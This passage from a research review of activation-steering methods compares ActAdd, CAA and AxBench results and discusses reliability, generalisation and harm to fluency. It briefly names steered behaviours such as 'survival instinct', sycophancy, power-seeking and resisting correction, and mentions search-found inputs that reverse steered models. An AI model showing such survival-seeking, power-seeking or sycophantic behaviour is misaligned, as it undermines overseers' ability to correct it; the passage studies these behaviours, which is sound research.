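| Preferring immediate reward | .49 | .81 | .66 | .94 |
| "Survival instinct" | .35 | .52 | .63 | .78 |
| Sycophancy | .63 | .67 | .60 | .63 |
| Refusal | .78 | .95 | .86 | .92 |

The vector and the prompt are about equally effective on average, at .68 and .66, but together they reach .80. The combination beats the prompt alone on five of the seven behaviours. This is much better evidence that steering adds to prompting than anything in v5, which took its prompting figures from another paper.

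The prompts were only about a sentence long, and the hallucination prompt, which told the model that it hallucinates a lot, slightly lowered the score. The researchers concede that better prompts might have worked better, but they see avoiding prompt tuning as an advantage of CAA. However, CAA requires collecting hundreds of labelled questions and searching for a layer and a multiplier.

The effects carried over unevenly to free-form answers, which GPT-4 scored out of 10. Adding the vector raised the score for accepting correction from 2.8 to 4.7 but left the score for refusal at 4.6. Larger multipliers made the text worse.

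Panickssery and colleagues also finetuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the same questions, a comparison that the ActAdd papers lack. For five of the seven behaviours, finetuning towards the behaviour gave higher scores on free-form answers than the vector did. Adding the vector to the finetuned model raised the score further for three. This doesn't confirm Turner's idea that steering reaches properties that finetuning can't, because the researchers didn't tune the finetuning settings, and more training might have had the same effect.

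CAA saved a modest amount of computation. Finetuning took ten minutes on two GPUs, and computing a CAA vector took under five minutes on one.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made a larger comparison, using 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. A steered model has to answer an ordinary instruction while bringing in an unrelated concept. A language model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three things: whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

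$$S=\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}.$$

An answer with 2 points for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency gets an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0, so gibberish scores 0 even if it mentions the concept often. Wu and colleagues chose each method's strength using some instructions and tested it on others.

| Method | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
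| Prompting | A language model writes a prompt that asks for the concept | .894 |
| LoReFT | Training learns edits to the activations | .741 |
| LoRA | Finetuning trains a small addition to the weights | .615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training finds a single steering vector | .543 |
| DiffMean | Average activation with the concept minus average without it | .239 |

DiffMean, a descendant of ActAdd, is the closest method to it in this table, but it uses an averaged vector and applies it to every token. It scores just over a quarter as high as prompting. ReFT-r1 also steers with one vector but scores more than twice as high as DiffMean, so the weakness seems to lie in how DiffMean finds its vector. Steering without optimization, which v1 presented as ActAdd's distinguishing feature, may be much less effective.

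Averaged differences did well on AxBench's other task, detecting whether a text contains a concept. Evidently, a direction that works well for detecting a concept can still work poorly for producing it.

AxBench's result looks worse for steering than CAA's, but the two studies used different tests. Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability of a single answer letter, so their score didn't penalize a vector that would have made longer text worse. They also tested steering combined with prompting, while AxBench compares the two methods. AxBench's prompts were probably stronger, since a language model wrote one for each concept.

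Later work suggests that AxBench scores depend on how well researchers set up each method. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features, had done badly on the benchmark. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervision to select and label the features, and got close to the LoRA score.

Stolfo and colleagues tested more directly whether a vector can replace an instruction. According to *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026), they found that vectors made by contrasting inputs with and without an instruction steer less than the instruction itself. Where researchers tested a strong prompt and a vector as alternatives, the prompt usually worked better. But none of these studies looked for an ability that only steering could bring out, so the "elicitation overhang" in v5 remains a hypothesis.

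### Inputs that move the wrong way

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect of steering varies greatly between inputs, so an average gain can hide many failures. For some concepts, accidental biases in the data account for much of this variation. Whether a behaviour could be steered depended mostly on the dataset and much less on the model.

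Braun and colleagues looked for the reason. They tested only CAA, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model and 36 multiple-choice datasets. They used 250 questions to make each vector and 500 to test it. They measured the difference between the model's logits, or raw scores, for the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that doesn't.

On about a third of the questions, steering moved this difference in the wrong direction. The share ranged from 3 percent in the best dataset to 50 percent in the worst. A shift in the wrong direction doesn't necessarily change the answer. If the difference falls from 3 to 2, the model still prefers the intended answer, with a probability of 88 percent instead of 95 (counting only the two options). The figure therefore overstates how often a user would see steering change the answer for the worse, but it shows that a vector with a good average effect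 can't be relied on for any one input.

Two properties of the data predicted which behaviours would respond. In the steerable datasets, the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. The positive and negative activations were also well separated along the steering vector. The researchers measured the separation as the distance between the two means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, relative to the spread $\sigma$ of each group:

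$$d'=\frac{|\mu_+-\mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}}.$$

If the group means are 1 and −1, a spread of 0.5 in each group gives a $d'$ of 4 and almost no overlap, while a spread of 2 gives a $d'$ of 1 and heavy overlap. When the groups overlap heavily, there may be no single direction for the behaviour that a steering vector could capture.

With hundreds of pairs, a researcher can check both properties before steering a model, but ActAdd uses a single pair, which gives only one difference and no measure of spread. This helps explain why Turner's group had to find working pairs by trial and error.

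Braun and colleagues also made vectors from the same questions using seven kinds of prompt, such as ones that put an instruction or worked examples before the question. The vectors performed about equally well, but some pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities between them ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. It is therefore risky to call any one of them *the* direction for a behaviour, as a reader might after seeing v5 describe features as directions.

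The finding about reversals may not apply to ActAdd, which affects later tokens less and whose tests mostly involve tone or topic. Turner and colleagues reported averages and success rates, which don't show how many individual texts moved in the wrong direction.

### Unfamiliar questions

In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) came closest to directly comparing a single pair with an average. They steered Llama 3 Instruct models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using CAA vectors from multiple-choice questions and vectors they labelled "ActAdd". They made the "ActAdd" vectors by contrasting two descriptions of behaviour, such as seeking control and deferring to humans.

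The label is only partly accurate, because the experiment combines ActAdd's data source, a single pair of prompts, with CAA's way of steering. Hao and colleagues took the vector from the last token, as in CAA, rather than from every position of the two prompts. They also applied it with CAA's formula instead of adding it at the front of the prompt, as ActAdd does.

On new multiple-choice questions of the same kind, CAA made the intended answers more common at strengths up to 2 on the smaller model and up to 6 on the larger one. At higher strengths, the models broke down. The single-pair vectors did badly on the smaller model but moved the larger one toward the intended answers. The comparison favors CAA because only its vectors came from the same dataset as the test questions.

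The second test was new to both kinds of vector. Another language model wrote 540 questions about nine behaviours, for instance whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the steered answers for behaviour and coherence, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings to get a combined score. Neither kind of vector clearly improved this score at any strength, and the single-pair vectors lowered it faster as the strength increased.

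This is a serious problem for practical use, though the evidence has limits. The researchers didn't check the ratings against human judgments, and because they multiplied the ratings, a loss of coherence could cancel out a real change in behaviour. Other studies found more transfer. CAA's effects carried over from multiple-choice to free-form answers, and Tan and colleagues found that vectors often generalise to reworded prompts, although some fail after reasonable changes to the prompt.

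Turner's group had also tested ActAdd on film reviews, which look nothing like the single word "Love" in its contrast pair. The vector still shifted the reviews' tone, and did so again when the group later reran the test. Tone may be easier to transfer than an inclination to seek power. Hao and colleagues' result doesn't overturn the finding on tone, but it is a reason to doubt that the finding extends to behaviours such as power-seeking.

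They also used a search algorithm and found inputs that reverse a steered model's answer. These inputs are so odd that an ordinary user would be unlikely to type them, but an attacker might. This weakens v5's untested suggestion that steering could protect models against prompt injection.

### Damage to knowledge and fluency

Panickssery and colleagues concluded that CAA barely affects general abilities. They tested it on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, which they reduced to two options per question. The model gave the correct answer an average probability of .63 without steering and between .57 and .65 with it. But guessing would score .50, so the unsteered model was only .13 above chance. Subtracting the hallucination vector had the worst effect, removing nearly half of that margin.

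Hao and colleagues used MMLU to find out how the damage depends on the number of pairs. They kept the strength at 2 and made the vectors from 1 to 89 multiple-choice questions. These are some of the average changes in the MMLU score, in percent of the unsteered score:

| Model | 1 pair | 2 pairs | 3 pairs | 5 pairs | 21 pairs | 89 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −30.7 | −8.9 | −4.8 | +3.2 | +2.1 | +3.7 |
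| Llama 3 70B | −60.0 | −31.6 | −17.3 | −9.0 | −13.8 | −8.4 |

A vector made from one pair does enormous damage here, but using five pairs avoids most of it. The table is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that larger models resist damage better, because the larger model loses more in every column. They based that conclusion on the coherence of written answers, which did deteriorate faster in the smaller model.

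The prompts in the pair used for the first column end in "A" and "B", so they differ in the letter as well as the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues had noticed that activations at the answer always separate by letter. Averaging over questions with the letters in both roles cancels this difference, but a single pair keeps it, and a push towards one letter would ruin scores on a multiple-choice exam. "Love" minus "Hate" contains no such push, so the first column doesn't show the harm done by ActAdd in general.

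Hao and colleagues measured perplexity by having the unsteered 8-billion-parameter model answer questions, then computing how probable the steered model found those answers. Perplexity rose on almost all topics, even at a steering strength of 1, and they concluded that steering harms performance. But the measure makes a rise nearly inevitable. On text drawn from the unsteered model, the average rise in log-perplexity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unsteered and steered distributions, which is never negative. Steering is meant to change the model's predictions, and any vector that does so raises this average, even if it improves the answers. Hao and colleagues took the most likely tokens instead of sampling at random, so the inequality doesn't strictly apply, but steering has little room to make those tokens more likely.

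Human-written text is a fairer test, and Turner's group had used it to test their wedding vector. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) reports that methods that steer every layer to reduce toxicity raise perplexity on 1,000 human-written passages by 24 to 26 percent on a Gemma model and by 12 percent on IBM's Granite. Earlier papers had reported increases of only 1.5 to 7.2 percent for such methods on the same Gemma model, but they used Wikipedia text. The choice of text can make steering look much safer than it is. These methods intervene far more heavily than a weak wedding vector at one layer, so their figures don't contradict the near-zero harm in that earlier test.

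The 2026 evidence also shows the disfluency that Turner and colleagues found in their rerun, at least for text that the model writes itself. In one of the comparisons in *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), constant steering raises perplexity from 23.0 to 48.6, while prompting raises it only to 24.1. One of the two language models used as judges preferred the steered answers to the unsteered ones 38 percent of the time, and the prompted answers 50 percent of the time. The method tested is again a descendant of activation addition, but the loss from constant steering isn't just an artefact of perplexity, since the judges' preferences also reflect it.

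### What later papers call ActAdd

Later papers still use ActAdd as a baseline, but they don't all use the name for the same method. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) distinguishes ActAdd, which uses one contrast pair and one position, from CAA, which uses many pairs and every position. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) uses "ActAdd" for a difference between averages over two sets of prompts, added at all positions, which is much closer to CAA. *Steering Awareness* (2025) does the reverse, applying the name CAA to a vector from a single prompt per concept.

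*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) lists ActAdd and CAA as separate baselines in a toxicity test on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports ActAdd results in truthfulness tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. These results are evidence about Turner's original method only if the steering vector comes from one pair of prompts and is added at the start of the text.
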